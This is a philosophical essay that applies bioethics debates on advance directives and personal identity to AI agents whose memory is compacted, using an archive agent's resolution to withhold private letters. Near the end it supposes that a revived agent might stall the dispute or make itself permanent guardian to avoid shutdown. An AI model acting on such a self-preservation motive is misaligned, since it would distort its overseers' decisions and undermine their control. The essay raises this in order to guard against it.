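Dworkin's best-known examples on this point concern a patient whose treatment can't wait. A Jehovah's Witness has signed a formal document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one out of weakness of will. He then has an accident, needs blood to survive, and asks for it. Across the examples, Dworkin varies the man's state of mind and what he will think afterwards.

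| State of mind when he asks for blood | What he will think later | Dworkin's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, but giving in to temptation | Not specified | Give the transfusion |
| Deranged by the accident | Appalled, once competent again | Withhold it |
| Competent, and finds that he wants to live | Appalled the next day | Give the transfusion |

In the first case, the man's plea overrides the document, even though he wrote it to guard against exactly this plea. The reason might be that the plea expresses what he wants now, or that he is still in charge of his life, so Dworkin needs another case to separate the two explanations.

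The deranged man wants the blood just as much, but he is no longer in charge of his life. If present desire were enough, giving him the transfusion would respect his autonomy, but Dworkin thinks it would violate it.

The verdict in favor of the document depends on the man's incapacity, not just on the horror he will feel when he recovers. In the third case, the man is competent when he asks for blood, and everybody is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would still give it to him. The second and third men will both regret the transfusion, so regret can't explain why Dworkin treats them differently. He thinks the deranged man's predicted regret matters only because it confirms that the man had not changed his mind while competent.

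The argument depends on accepting both verdicts. Someone who would give the deranged man blood because he is begging for it has no reason to accept Dworkin's conclusion. The verdict on the competent man is harder to reject, because rejecting it would mean letting him die, against his wishes, for the sake of an opinion he will hold tomorrow. In an appendix note, Dworkin adds that people who fail to live up to their convictions under great temptation can still be exercising autonomy. He thinks it would be a serious mistake to confuse someone who doesn't use their capacity to follow their convictions with someone who has lost it.

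A later agent that knows about its old commitment and rejects it resembles the competent man. An operator can't dismiss the rejection on the grounds that the earlier agent would object if restored. The deranged man's case, which best supports following the past decision, depends on an emergency. He will recover, but he needs the blood before anyone can ask him again. If his doctors could stop the bleeding for a day, they could ask him in the morning instead of relying on the document, and agents can usually wait in this way.

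### Ulysses contracts

People with bipolar disorder or recurrent psychosis are closer than Margo to an agent whose earlier state is recoverable, because they may lose capacity during an episode and regain it afterwards, sometimes many times. Some write psychiatric advance directives, recording how they want to be treated in a future crisis. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, studied a stronger kind, in which the signer consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under stated conditions. People also call these Ulysses contracts, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, the signer can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances it was written for.

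Few legal systems provide for these contracts. The Netherlands has done so since 2008, but a Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that few people complete one and that clinicians rarely base compulsory care on one. According to Scholten and colleagues, one obstacle is that legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, too long to help in a crisis. German law makes advance directives binding but doesn't let patients set their own conditions for involuntary treatment. England and Wales had no specific provision when Scholten and colleagues wrote. A new Mental Health Act received Royal Assent there on 18 December 2025, as the Royal College of Psychiatrists reported in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). The Act covers "advance choice documents", but Rethink Mental Illness, in *The Mental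 Health Act 2025*, expects none of its main terms to start before 2027, and the government plans to phase them in over ten years.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people with the diagnosis, of whom 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding. Of those, 89% gave distorted thinking during illness as a reason. Among the 65 who rejected it, 40% said that their thinking when unwell is valid. The survey had a response rate of under 6%, so these figures may not represent everyone with bipolar disorder, but they do show that supporters want to bind themselves because they expect to lose the ability to judge and trust the judgment they have when well.

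An agent could attempt something similar. Suppose the archive agent had written, "Do not let any later stage of me publish these letters, whatever reasons it gives." By the standard for patients, this instruction would bind the later agent only if that agent had lost the capacity to judge. Scholten and colleagues point out that overriding the refusal of someone who still has capacity would be impermissible, and they report that clinicians find it hard to tell when a directive's early warning signs amount to a loss of capacity. Compaction usually removes information and leaves capacity intact, so the instruction would normally have no more force than the document of the Jehovah's Witness who changed his mind. The archive could still lock the publishing tool as a precaution, but it would be acting on its own authority and could not claim to be enforcing the agent's autonomy.

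A self-binding directive can also work without force. When a person refuses admission, relatives and professionals can use the document to remind them of what they decided when well, and may persuade them to go to hospital. Nobody overrides the patient, because the earlier decision is only something for them to consider. This use of a directive is the easiest to apply to AI agents.

### Approval after the fact

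Another way to justify overriding someone's present wishes is to predict that they will approve later. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "Thank You Theory" of civil commitment. According to Peele's *Mental Health and Law* (1976), a review of Stone's book of the same name, the test is whether a patient who has regained their rationality would thank the doctors for confining and treating them against their will. Stone's conditions included an assurance that the treatment would be effective.

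Many patients later approve of their involuntary admission, but a doctor who commits a patient expecting this will often be wrong. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study of ten European countries, interviewed 1,353 involuntary patients after three months and found that 62.6% approved of their admission. Only about two thirds of the patients in the study were interviewed, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 42%, if all the others disapproved, to about 75%, if they all approved. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial.

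The deeper objection is that treatment may produce the approval. Patients who have been medicated and depend on their doctors for discharge have reasons to agree with them besides being convinced. *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process*, by Bursztajn, Gutheil and colleagues, reports a related pattern at a Boston hospital in the early 1980s. Voluntary patients who wanted to leave against medical advice had to give three days' notice, during which the clinician could ask a court to commit them. Patients withdrew their notice in 40 of the 45 cases (89%) in which the clinician sought commitment or would have sought it, but in only 16 of the other 26 (62%). The paper calls such a change of heart "perhaps grateful, perhaps compliant". Sicker patients were more likely both to withdraw their notice and to have a clinician who wanted them committed, so pressure may not explain the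 whole difference. Coercion also does not always produce thanks. In the ten-country study, patients who had received forced medication were less likely to consider their admission justified (57.7%) than those who had not (64.6%).

*Precedent Autonomy, Surviving Interests, and Advance Medical Decisionmaking* gives a more careful defence of relying on what people want at another time. It argues that doctors should respect a patient's most inclusive preference, the one the patient preferred to satisfy over competing ones. For example, somebody may want to live and also want not to live with dementia, and may have decided which matters more if the two conflict. That decision is more inclusive than either wish alone. A competent patient's latest preference is almost always the most inclusive, but when capacity is declining, an earlier one may be. The same reasoning can support subsequent consent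 when capacity is returning. A patient may want to refuse a drug during a psychotic episode, but after recovering they can weigh that refusal against their wish to be well.

This account explains why later consent could matter, but the objection about treatment remains, because the drug may also have changed how the patient ranks the two wishes. The problem is worse for agents, because the operator's intervention selects the text that the agent's answer depends on. An operator who wants approval for restoring a commitment can put it into the agent's context and ask whether the agent is glad to have it back, while one who wants approval for dropping it can leave it out and ask whether the agent is content to continue. The agent may say yes in both cases, and neither answer would show that the intervention was right.

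### Informing the later agent

Giving the later agent its lost commitment avoids most of this difficulty, provided the operator wants a decision from the agent, not thanks. The operator pauses the agent before it publishes and adds to its context the resolution in its original words, the reasons for it, the fact that the agent made it without instructions from anyone, and a statement that the agent is free to keep or drop it. That last statement would be false if the archive's owner had set the rule.

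Suppose the agent had withheld the family's letters because their lawyer refused permission, a reason that fits in one sentence. Suppose too that the agent's current work includes a later letter in which the same lawyer grants permission. Neither stage had both facts. Once the later agent recovers the earlier reason, it can see that the refusal has lapsed and publish the letters. Doing so countermands the resolution to withhold them, and on Dworkin's account the countermand is valid because a competent agent made it knowingly. Without the lawyer's later letter, the agent would presumably have kept to the resolution, and there would have been no disagreement to settle. Either way, the archive acts on a present decision and doesn't have to decide how much authority the past one had.

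An agent that decides to keep the commitment may only be obeying the restored text. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent that received its lost instruction again followed it almost every time. That is welcome when the text is an instruction, but it is a problem here because an agent that follows any restored text hasn't judged whether it should. The operator can check for this by restoring the same resolution to copies of the agent with a reason that has plainly expired, such as the family's request for a delay until a date now past. If those copies also withhold the letters, the agent is probably obeying the text, and its reaffirmation of the real commitment is weak evidence that it judged the commitment worth keeping.

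Copies that receive the real reasons may also disagree. If six out of ten keep the resolution and four drop it, the agent probably regards the question as close. The archive should then look at their reasons or decide for itself, because following whichever copy happens to continue the job would leave the decision mostly to chance.

### Why forgetting is not a countermand

If nobody tells the later agent about the resolution and it publishes the letters, it will have acted against the resolution without cancelling it, because it never weighed its plan to publish against the earlier wish to withhold them. For the same reason, the plan isn't the agent's most inclusive preference under the inclusive-preference account.

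English law might seem inconsistent with this. Under the *Mental Capacity Act*, an advance decision becomes invalid if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision, and the Act doesn't expressly require that they remembered the decision at the time. A written refusal of an operation also doesn't apply if the patient is competent and consents to the operation, even if they have forgotten the refusal.

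But the patient's consent is decisive because the patient is competent and the body is theirs, whether or not that consent also cancels the old refusal. The archive agent has no comparable claim over another family's letters, so its wish to publish counts only if the archive has left the choice to it or if the wish is well informed. The archive also knows that the agent has forgotten something relevant. A surgeon who knew that a patient had once refused an operation, and had since forgotten both the refusal and a good reason for it, ought to mention both before operating. If the surgeon kept quiet, few people would take the patient's signature as evidence of a change of mind.

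### When the grounds do not fit

The resolution in the original example rested on a remark in one letter that changed the meaning of thirty others. The remedy is harder to apply there because the letters and the current work don't fit in the context window together. If the later agent keeps all its current work and needs 50,000 tokens to reason and answer, it has 400,000 left for letters and must leave out a third of the collection.

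One reply is to write a fuller summary. A summary of 400,000 tokens could keep two thirds of the correspondence word for word, and the archive may need far less than that. At about 400 tokens a page, 31 letters of two pages each come to

$$31\times2\times400=24{,}800$$

tokens, which fit easily. The later agent could then read the remark and the thirty letters for itself and judge whether the one really changes the others. For many commitments this would be enough.

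However, the earlier agent chose those 31 letters. A letter in another donor's box might show the remark was a family joke, and the later agent wouldn't know to ask for it. The later agent can check the earlier agent's inference from the letters it receives, but it has to trust the earlier agent about the rest. Some reasons can't be conveyed by a selection of letters. If the resolution rested on small hints scattered through hundreds of letters, an extract that left most of them out would make the resolution look unfounded.

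The archive could instead have the agent read everything in parts. It could divide the letters into two batches of 300,000 tokens, but two letters picked at random would then have about an even chance of falling into different batches, and the agent would never have them in context together. A better plan is to divide the letters into three blocks of 200,000 tokens and load two at a time, with the current work, into separate copies of the agent. Three loadings cover all three pairs of blocks, so every pair of letters appears together in at least one copy. That would catch a remark that changes the meaning of a single letter. It would not catch everything that depends on three letters, because the chance that three random letters fall into three different blocks is

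$$1\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{2}{9}$$

No copy would have those three letters in view at once. The archive would also have three verdicts, each based on two thirds of the correspondence, and somebody would have to combine them. If the agent instead carried notes from one loading to the next, it would again rely on summaries, and a detail that seemed trivial in the first loading could be missing from them when it became important in the third.

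Retrieval, in which the agent searches the stored letters and opens the ones it wants, is usually the best of these replies. The restored commitment gives the agent a family name to search for and a reason to search, which the agents in Salle and colleagues' saved-history experiment may not have had. The agent can also follow leads that nobody selected for it. But search works best when the agent knows what it is looking for. The earlier agent noticed a remark that changed how thirty letters read, without looking for it, because it had all the letters in context.

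The archive could also shorten the current work. To fit all 600,000 tokens of letters and keep the same reserve, it would have to cut the work from 550,000 tokens to 350,000. This creates the same problem, since the 200,000 tokens it removes might include the conversation in which the family consented.

None of this makes the later agent incompetent. The *Mental Capacity Act* requires patients to use or weigh the information relevant to a decision, which need not include every page of their medical history, and people constantly make sound decisions from other people's summaries. How much the limit matters depends on why the later agent rejects the commitment. If it does so because the family has read the remark and still wants the letters online, the archive can treat the rejection as a countermand. The missing letters hardly matter in that case, since the objection to publishing was presumably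 on the family's behalf. If the later agent rejects the commitment because it finds the earlier interpretation unconvincing after reading 31 letters, it is disagreeing with an agent that had read the whole collection. The archive can't safely treat that rejection as a countermand, because the later agent may not have seen the evidence that justified the resolution.

### When the weights have changed

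If a model with a window of 1,200,000 tokens became available, the archive could load all the letters and all the current work into it, with 50,000 tokens to spare, but the agent would then be running on different weights.

The new model may judge the question better than either earlier stage. But if it rejects the resolution, the archive can't simply report that its agent changed its mind. The case for treating the later agent's rejection as a countermand has so far depended on the fact that compaction doesn't change the weights, so restoring the text restores most of what the earlier agent had to reason with. A different model has the text but may care about different things. Its decision is more like that of a new curator who reads a predecessor's file and lifts a restriction. The job may entitle the new curator to do this, but the predecessor may still think the restriction was right.

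How much this matters depends on how the weights changed. If the provider released a new model for reasons unrelated to the archive, the archive can reasonably let that model decide, as long as it shows the model the resolution and the reasons for it. The case is different if the archive found its agent too cautious and trained it on examples of agents publishing private letters without hesitation. The retrained agent may fully understand the resolution and still reject it, but its rejection would be a product of the training, like the thanks of a patient whose doctors had medicated them into agreeing.

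If the old weights are still available, the archive can check for this effect by giving both models the same text. If the old model also drops the resolution once it has the new facts, the retraining probably made no difference to the decision. If only the retrained model drops it, the archive should not describe the result as the agent's own change of mind.

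## When the earlier and later agents disagree

Suppose the archive restores its agent to the state just before the first compaction, briefs it fairly and asks it about the family's letters. This earlier agent says to withhold them. The later agent then reads the old resolution, the awkward remark and the thirty letters whose meaning the remark supposedly changes. It finds the interpretation far-fetched and still wants to publish. The earlier agent has the whole correspondence in its context, which the later one lacks, but it knows about the later agent's weeks of dealings with the donors only from a briefing.

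Re-instantiating the earlier agent leaves the later one running, so the two can disagree directly. Margo's doctors never face this, because her directive can't answer objections or raise new ones. Even if the imaginary drug restored her competence for an afternoon, they would have only one person to ask. The archive no longer has to guess what the earlier agent would say, but it has no obvious rule for choosing between the two agents' opinions.

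### The different-person objection

Dworkin's defence of directives assumes that the signer and the patient are the same person. He describes the signer's power over later treatment as autonomy, meaning people's control over the course of their own lives, which fits only if the later stage belongs to the signer's life. He believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but admits that if he is wrong, he would have to abandon many of his arguments and conclusions.

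Dresser, in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, attacks this assumption using the philosopher Derek Parfit's Complex View. On that view, identity comes in degrees, depending on how strongly memories, intentions, beliefs and desires connect one stage of a life with another. If few connections remain, the patient may be a different person from the one who signed the directive, and Dresser sees "no particular reason" why the signer should decide the patient's fate rather than somebody else. According to Buford (2014), in *Descendants and Advance Directives*, Allen Buchanan called this the slavery argument and David DeGrazia called it the someone-else problem. Buchanan's label is harsh, but it fits if the objection is right, because a directive would then let one person control what happens to another.

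Dresser retells a story of Parfit's about a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. When he does ask, Parfit thinks his wife could plausibly believe he can't release her, because she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists. But the same theory of identity can also support the other side, because, as Dresser points out, one could ask why a promise to someone who no longer exists should bind her when keeping it would thwart the husband she has now.

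The best-known replies depend on how much dementia destroys. Buchanan argues in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988) that severe dementia removes some of the preconditions for being a person, so there is no second person whose claims could compete with the signer's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan and Dan Brock give the signer "something like a property right" over a successor who is not a person, presumably much like people's right to decide what happens to their corpse. The encyclopedia calls this controversial because the successor is still conscious.

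Jeff McMahan reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that one individual has replaced another. He argues that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological ties to those times weaken, so the signer and the patient can have separate interests within one life. If the patient is no longer a person, he thinks the signer's interests should take priority, partly because they belong to the longer and more unified part of that life.

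These replies do little for the earlier agent, because they favour the signer only when the patient has stopped being a person. Buchanan and Brock accept that nobody may commandeer the affairs of a successor who is still one. The encyclopedia mentions a doubt about whether real dementia or brain damage ever produces a different individual without destroying personhood. For compacted agents, that would be the normal case. The weights stay the same, so if the earlier agent counts as a person, the later one very probably does too. The earlier agent isn't even the longer part of the job. If each stretch before a compaction filled 900,000 tokens, the job has used

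$$4\times900{,}000+550{,}000=4{,}150{,}000$$

tokens so far, and the earlier agent did the first 22% of it.

The archive could argue that compaction doesn't create a new agent, which is plausible, but that wouldn't settle the dispute. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, notes that many patients who have lost a value keep enough memory and personality to be the same person on almost any theory of personal identity, but we still have to ask whether the lost value counts. Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, likewise separates the someone-else problem (whether the later self is a different person) from the "problem of normative authority" (whether a former self may decide for a later one against the later one's will).

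### Two agents from one saved state

Running the earlier agent again makes the question of identity harder to avoid. The archive copied the agent's state just before the first compaction and started the copy this week. The original run had already continued from that state, through four compactions, to become the later agent. So the copy, or revived agent, and the later agent both descend from the saved state, which philosophers call branching. Both have the resolution in their history, but the revived agent is not the later agent's past.

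The agent in the saved state can't be identical to both the revived agent and the later agent, because those two would then be identical to each other. They aren't, since the archive can stop one while the other keeps working. Parfit used the imagined case of a person who divides in two to argue that psychological connection and continuity are what matter in survival, rather than identity. Both descendants can have that connection and continuity with the original.

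People might try to pick one branch as the real continuation, but their answer will depend on what they take the agent to be. If the agent is its weights, both branches are the same agent, and so is every conversation a stranger has with the same model, though nobody would consult those about who may publish the letters. If the agent is the text it has accumulated, the revived agent is a much closer match. If it is whoever now holds the job, with its files, permissions and correspondents, only the later agent qualifies. The facts about compaction don't determine which of these definitions the archive should use.

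When Margo signed her directive, she was deciding about a future she expected to live through. A revived agent that insists on withholding the letters is telling another agent, working at the same time, what to do. That looks like control over someone else's life, and Dworkin's argument doesn't establish a right to such control.

But branching defeats less of the earlier agent's claim than this suggests. The agent made its resolution before the branches separated, so the resolution is part of the later agent's past whether or not anyone runs a copy, and it keeps whatever claim it had on the later agent last month. The revived agent's new verdict has no authority over the later agent, but it is valuable evidence from a reader who knows all the letters. The archive should record the resolution and the verdict separately.

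*Authority without identity* (Persad 2018) offers another possible ground for the earlier agent's claim. Persad grants for the sake of argument that the patient is a different individual from the signer, but answers Dresser that there is a particular reason to listen to the signer because the signer occupied the patient's body first. People already seem to have rights over their bodies that last after death, such as the right to refuse organ donation. In one of Persad's cases, Mary Frances refuses in writing to let anyone use her body for a transplant, but a surgeon later puts Julia's healthy brain into it. Mary Frances no longer exists, but Persad thinks she plausibly keeps some claim on the body Julia now lives in.

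An agent has no obvious counterpart to a body. Many other runs use the same weights, and the files and the publishing tool belong to the archive. The earlier agent held the job first, but people who leave a job don't normally keep the right to direct their successors.

### The case for the earlier agent

The simplest argument for letting the earlier agent decide is that it had the evidence behind the resolution. It had read every letter, and the later agent has read 31. That is a good reason to believe the earlier agent about what the remark means, but it doesn't give that agent the authority to decide. A visiting historian who had read the whole collection would be just as credible and would have no such authority.

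The reasons that matter may also have changed. Suppose both agents agree that the remark is embarrassing, but the later agent has seen several relatives joke about it in their emails. The archive would do better to divide the question, relying mainly on the earlier agent for what the remark means and on the later agent for how the family has behaved since. Neither agent is particularly qualified to say whether the letters should go online.

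Franklin-Hall gives a better argument for the earlier agent, one that doesn't treat either stage as the sole authority. On Franklin-Hall's Revision Model, a person's former value still bears on what is good for them until they revise it, which they can do only if they still understand what they valued and why. Ms. Bell, for example, has fairly advanced dementia and takes real joy in giving away heirlooms that she used to want to keep in the family. When her daughter reminds her of that wish, she jokes and changes the subject. If she can no longer understand why the heirlooms mattered, her old wish still counts, alongside her present pleasure in giving them away.

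By this test, the later agent can revise its resolution once it has read the reasons, provided 31 letters are enough for it to understand them. If they aren't, it is in something like Ms. Bell's position on this one point, however well it reasons about everything else. Franklin-Hall is concerned with what is good for a person, and an agent may have no good of its own. The test is still useful to the archive for telling an informed change of mind from an uninformed one.

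### The case for the later agent

Dresser thinks doctors should act on the patient's present interests. Competent people judge what would make life worth living by the abilities and activities they have at the time. Illness can change both, and patients who have become incompetent can no longer revise their decisions to match. They also can no longer value having made those decisions, so they gain nothing when doctors honour them and may suffer as a result.

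The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a related argument, also from Dresser, that a surrogate has to decide how the patient's life should go from now on. If the patient's past interests went unfulfilled, that is unfortunate, but nothing anyone does today can change the past.

Walsh writes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that clinical practice favours the preferences patients express after the onset of dementia, whereas the received view in philosophy gives decisive weight to the ones they had at onset. Walsh finds the received view inadequate. Some of the pull towards the present patient may come from her being the only one who can still argue her case. If so, that part of the pull gives no reason to favour the later AI agent when an archive makes it possible to consult both.

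The encyclopedia gives two replies on Dworkin's behalf to the forward-looking argument. The first is that people can often satisfy a past interest now. Giving dolls to an adult who once loved them is pointless, but preserving a dead sailor's wooden boat for his sake makes sense, because he cared about the boat itself and not only about enjoying it. The second is that critical interests remain the patient's own as long as she survives as the same individual.

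The reply about the boat holds for the archive even if the two agents are different individuals. The resolution was meant to protect the family's privacy, which the archive can still do. But like the sailor, the earlier agent gets only a claim to consideration, not the power to overrule anyone. The other reply assumes that the earlier and later agents are the same individual, which is part of the dispute.

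Dresser's appeal to present interests fits the archive agent badly. A patient has to live with the result of her treatment, but publishing the letters will hardly affect the later agent, which will go through another compaction and finish the job. The family will have to live with the result, so the argument favours their present interests over those of either agent.

It can also count against keeping a commitment that no longer protects anyone. Dresser imagines a patient who used to want aggressive treatment but now has little or no interest in staying alive, and asks whether he must receive it, at great expense, just because he once wanted it. Similarly, if every member of the family has read the remark and wants the letters online, the archive would have trouble justifying a refusal based only on an old resolution.

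The later agent is the one that has to act. If agents have anything like a conscience, that could be a reason to let it decline to publish letters it thinks should stay private, but not a reason to let it publish letters. A nurse who may refuse to assist at an operation doesn't gain the right to perform one. In this dispute the later agent wants to publish, so an appeal to conscience doesn't help it. The encyclopedia attributes to Seana Shiffrin the view that autonomy protects people's ability to control their own experiences by making choices, even when they can no longer express deeper values. That view doesn't help the later agent either, because the letters are not its own experiences.

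To judge how seriously to take a patient's present wish, Carter suggests that decision-makers look for what the patient authentically prefers, considering settled dispositions as well as past decisions. Carter adapts John Christman's idea that an authentic preference is one the person is not alienated from. Dworkin seems to require that the preference fit a coherent life story, but Carter does not. The archive could apply Carter's test by showing the later agent that its instruction to publish lost the words "after the exclusion" between the third and fourth summaries. If the agent then disowns its wish, the wish was probably a product of the summary. If it keeps the wish and gives good reasons in run after run, the wish looks settled, and the archive should take those reasons seriously.

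### Weighting each agent by psychological connection

A compromise would be to weigh the earlier agent's wishes in proportion to its psychological connection with the later one. Parfit holds that a commitment weakens as these connections weaken, and Franklin-Hall notes that one could accept that past values matter and still discount them in this way.

Anyone deciding how much the earlier agent's wishes should count would first have to measure how closely the two agents are connected. The connection is complete if measured by shared weights but almost absent if measured by retained text, since a 2,000-token summary that replaces 900,000 tokens is about 0.2% as long. The earlier agent's wishes could therefore count in full or hardly at all, depending on the measure used.

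Even an agreed measure of connection would be easy to abuse. Suppose each compaction preserves 80% of the remaining connection. After four compactions, the earlier agent's wishes would have a weight of $0.8^4\approx0.41$. If the operator had set a lower threshold for compaction and the same work had needed eight compactions, the weight would be $0.8^8\approx0.17$. That change in a setting would cut the weight by more than half, so an operator who disliked the earlier agent's wishes could reduce their weight by compacting more often.

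DeGrazia proposes that an earlier self has more reason for concern about a later stage if it sees that stage as a true part of its life story. An objection in the encyclopedia is that rational concern for one's future shouldn't be a matter of choice. This objection is stronger for an AI agent, which can declare in one sentence that it identifies with all its successors or with none.

Weighting the earlier agent's judgment by psychological connection also discounts it wrongly for this decision. Connection may affect whether the earlier agent's interests are also the later agent's, but not whether the earlier agent is right about the letters, since a revived agent would have read them all even if it had almost nothing in common with the later one.

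In unpublished work described in the encyclopedia, Jaworska weighs what each side stands to lose. If a patient once had only a weak preference to die, because she didn't want to complicate relations with relatives she cared little about, Jaworska thinks her present interest in living should win. More controversially, she thinks it should also win against a serious wish to preserve the shape of a life. Comparing stakes suits the archive better than measuring psychological connection. The archive can end a delay but can't undo publication, so the comparison favours waiting, whichever agent asks for it.

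### Letting someone else decide

The arguments for giving either agent authority come from the idea that people should govern their own lives, but the letters are not part of either agent's life. The archive's owner holds them, the family is exposed if the letters go online, and the archive can usually reach both. The archive could show the family the remark and ask whether they object, and the owner could then decide within whatever terms the donors agreed to. Each agent could write a short case citing particular letters or messages and check the other's for errors.

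This takes time, and people use agents partly to avoid making every decision themselves. Showing the family the remark might also cause some of the harm the resolution was meant to prevent, for example by revealing an affair. The archive might have to approach one relative first or describe the problem in general terms. Relatives may also disagree with one another. Archivists faced these problems long before they had AI agents, and giving one of the agents authority over the letters wouldn't solve them.

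The owner may also care more about the publication date than the family. Dresser criticises a Massachusetts court for hiding such interests behind a patient's supposed wishes. In *In re Spring* (1980), which Dworkin cites as the case of a patient who had enjoyed physical activity, the court allowed doctors to end dialysis for a conscious 78-year-old because his wife and son said he would have wanted it. The opinion gave no clear evidence of what he had wanted when competent, and he had apparently accepted the treatment at that time. An owner who publishes to meet a deadline should give that as the reason rather than attribute the decision to whichever agent agreed.

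The most convincing answer for the archive is to refer the decision to the people affected and keep the letters offline until somebody decides. This answer is less convincing when a commitment concerns the agent itself. Suppose the earlier agent had asked the archive not to let anyone train other models on its working notes, and the later agent doesn't mind. If agents have interests, both of them are among those affected. Branching allows a solution that no patient has, because each agent can decide about the notes from its own branch. Only the notes from before the split remain in dispute, and the archive can safely hold those back, since it could release them later. No such division is possible for Margo, whose doctors can't both treat her and let her die, or for the letters, which the archive can't both publish and keep private.

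### When the owner gave the instruction

If the archive's owner ordered the restriction, the four positions reduce to one, because only the owner can lift it. The revived agent can report what the owner said, but the transcript is better evidence. If the later agent reports that the owner has since changed the order, the archive should find the message in which the owner changed it.

While the agent was under orders to withhold the letters, it may have independently concluded that they should be withheld. If the owner then lifts the restriction, the agent's own reasons for withholding them still apply. The agent should tell the owner about the remark before publishing, but the owner still decides.

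### Earlier states that disagree with one another

A human's directives come in a single order. Wijsbek discusses the euthanasia request of Mrs. Cornel, who wrote her directive in 2012, after a diagnosis of early Alzheimer's disease, and updated it three years later in the presence of her family doctor. People might dispute other things about the directive, but they could tell which version was the latest.

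States from one unbranched run also have a chronological order, so the archive's operators can use the last state that still had the relevant grounds. They should first run each state several times to check that the states really disagree.

Agent states on different branches don't follow a single order from earlier to later, as a patient's decisions do. Both the revived agent and the later agent can give a verdict now, and the archive could make either verdict the most recent by asking that agent again. A rule that the latest decision wins would therefore let whoever schedules the questions choose the outcome. The archive should instead look for the fact or passage that one agent had and the other lacked, and give it to both. If they still disagree, whoever makes the decision should be told that well-informed runs of the same model reached different verdicts.

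### Why copies don't get extra votes

An operator can run a hundred copies of either agent, and might be tempted to let them vote. Voting works well when voters make separate mistakes. Copies share their weights and their text, so if one of them has misread the remark, most of the others probably have too. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

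$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always err together. If $\rho$ is 0.9 for copies of the revived agent, a hundred copies count as $100/90.1$, or about 1.1, independent judges, and a million still count as about 1.1. If the archive instead asks one copy and one equally reliable human reader, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the two count as $2/1.3$, or about 1.5. These correlations are invented, but they show why adding a second kind of reader can help more than adding another 99 copies.

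Repeated runs still show how settled an agent's answer is, but they don't give that answer more authority. If an operator counted them as votes, they could win any dispute by making more copies of the side they preferred. If agents have interests, a hundred copies might have a hundred claims to decent treatment. That would be a reason to hesitate before making them, but it wouldn't entitle them to outvote anyone about the family's letters.

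### A revived agent that changes its mind

The Russian's wife couldn't ask the young man to release her from her promise, but an operator can consult something close to the earlier agent by reviving a copy from its saved state. Suppose the copy reads that the whole family has seen the remark and consented, and now says to publish. If anyone can release the later agent from the resolution, the copy can. Somebody might object that the resolution still stands because the agent in the saved state never gave it up, but the copy has the same weights, letters and reasons as that agent and differs only in knowing more.

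Operators could easily manufacture a release of this kind. If the older husband could bring back his younger self, argue with him for a week, and start again with a fresh copy whenever he lost, one of the copies would probably give in eventually. The later agent could do the same to copies of the earlier one.

The archive should show the revived agent the relevant documents before it hears any arguments, and check whether most fresh copies change their minds after reading only the documents. If the revived agent changes its mind only after a long debate, it may have been persuaded by a good argument or worn down by a persistent opponent. To find out which, the archive can write the winning argument in a paragraph and give it to copies that took no part in the debate.

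### A stake in being kept running

Margo's competent self can't prolong her existence by drawing out the dispute over her directive, but a revived agent might be able to. Models interviewed by Anima Labs said they would prefer to continue. If a revived agent has that preference and expects the archive to shut it down as soon as it answers, it has a reason to call for further study or to propose itself as permanent guardian of the letters. The later agent could have a similar reason to insist that nobody needs a second opinion. It is not known whether such motives affect disputes over commitments, but the archive can guard against them with little effort.

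Before questioning the revived agent, the archive should decide what will happen to it afterwards, make sure that this doesn't depend on its answers, and tell it so. Promising to keep the saved state requires only storage. The archive could also test whether the agent's prospects influence its answers by telling half the copies that they will run for another week and the other half that they will stop after answering. Clearly different verdicts on the letters between the two groups would show that they do. The archive would have to keep its word to both groups, or later copies would have good reason not to believe it.

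The archive also makes it possible to end the disagreement by shutting down the later agent and continuing the job from the saved state. But doing so may wrong the later agent, if agents can be wronged at all.

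## Assigning responsibility for what compaction removed

Nobody decides which memories a person with dementia will lose, but people set up the process that dropped the family's name from the archive agent's summary, even if only by accepting defaults. If the archive's owner now argues that the agent is free to publish because it no longer holds the commitment, it matters who let the commitment disappear and how hard it would have been to keep.

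### The people and models involved

The laboratory that trained the model influenced how it summarises. Salle and colleagues note that the coding-tool company Cursor includes self-summarisation when it trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If the rewards depend only on finishing tasks, a model will presumably learn to keep what it needs to finish them, which seldom includes a decision to leave something alone.

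Laboratories that offer compaction as a service also decide which content it preserves exactly. When OpenAI's service compacts automatically, it keeps the declarations of tools the developer added mid-conversation, however many times it compacts. A tool declaration is easier to protect than a commitment because it arrives as a separately labelled item. A now-deprecated default prompt from Anthropic came closer to covering commitments by listing promises made to the user among the things to keep. The archive agent hadn't promised anyone anything, so a summariser following that prompt might still have left out its resolution.

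Harness developers usually set the compaction threshold, and their choices vary widely. Docker's agents compact at 90% of the window unless the operator changes the setting, while Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, compacts at 50%. In a 1,000,000-token window, the lower setting would have triggered compaction at 500,000 tokens, before the archive agent had finished reading 600,000 tokens of letters. No stage of the agent would then have had all the letters in context, and the agent might never have connected the remark with the thirty letters it affects. The threshold can therefore determine what an agent is able to decide, as well as what compaction later removes.

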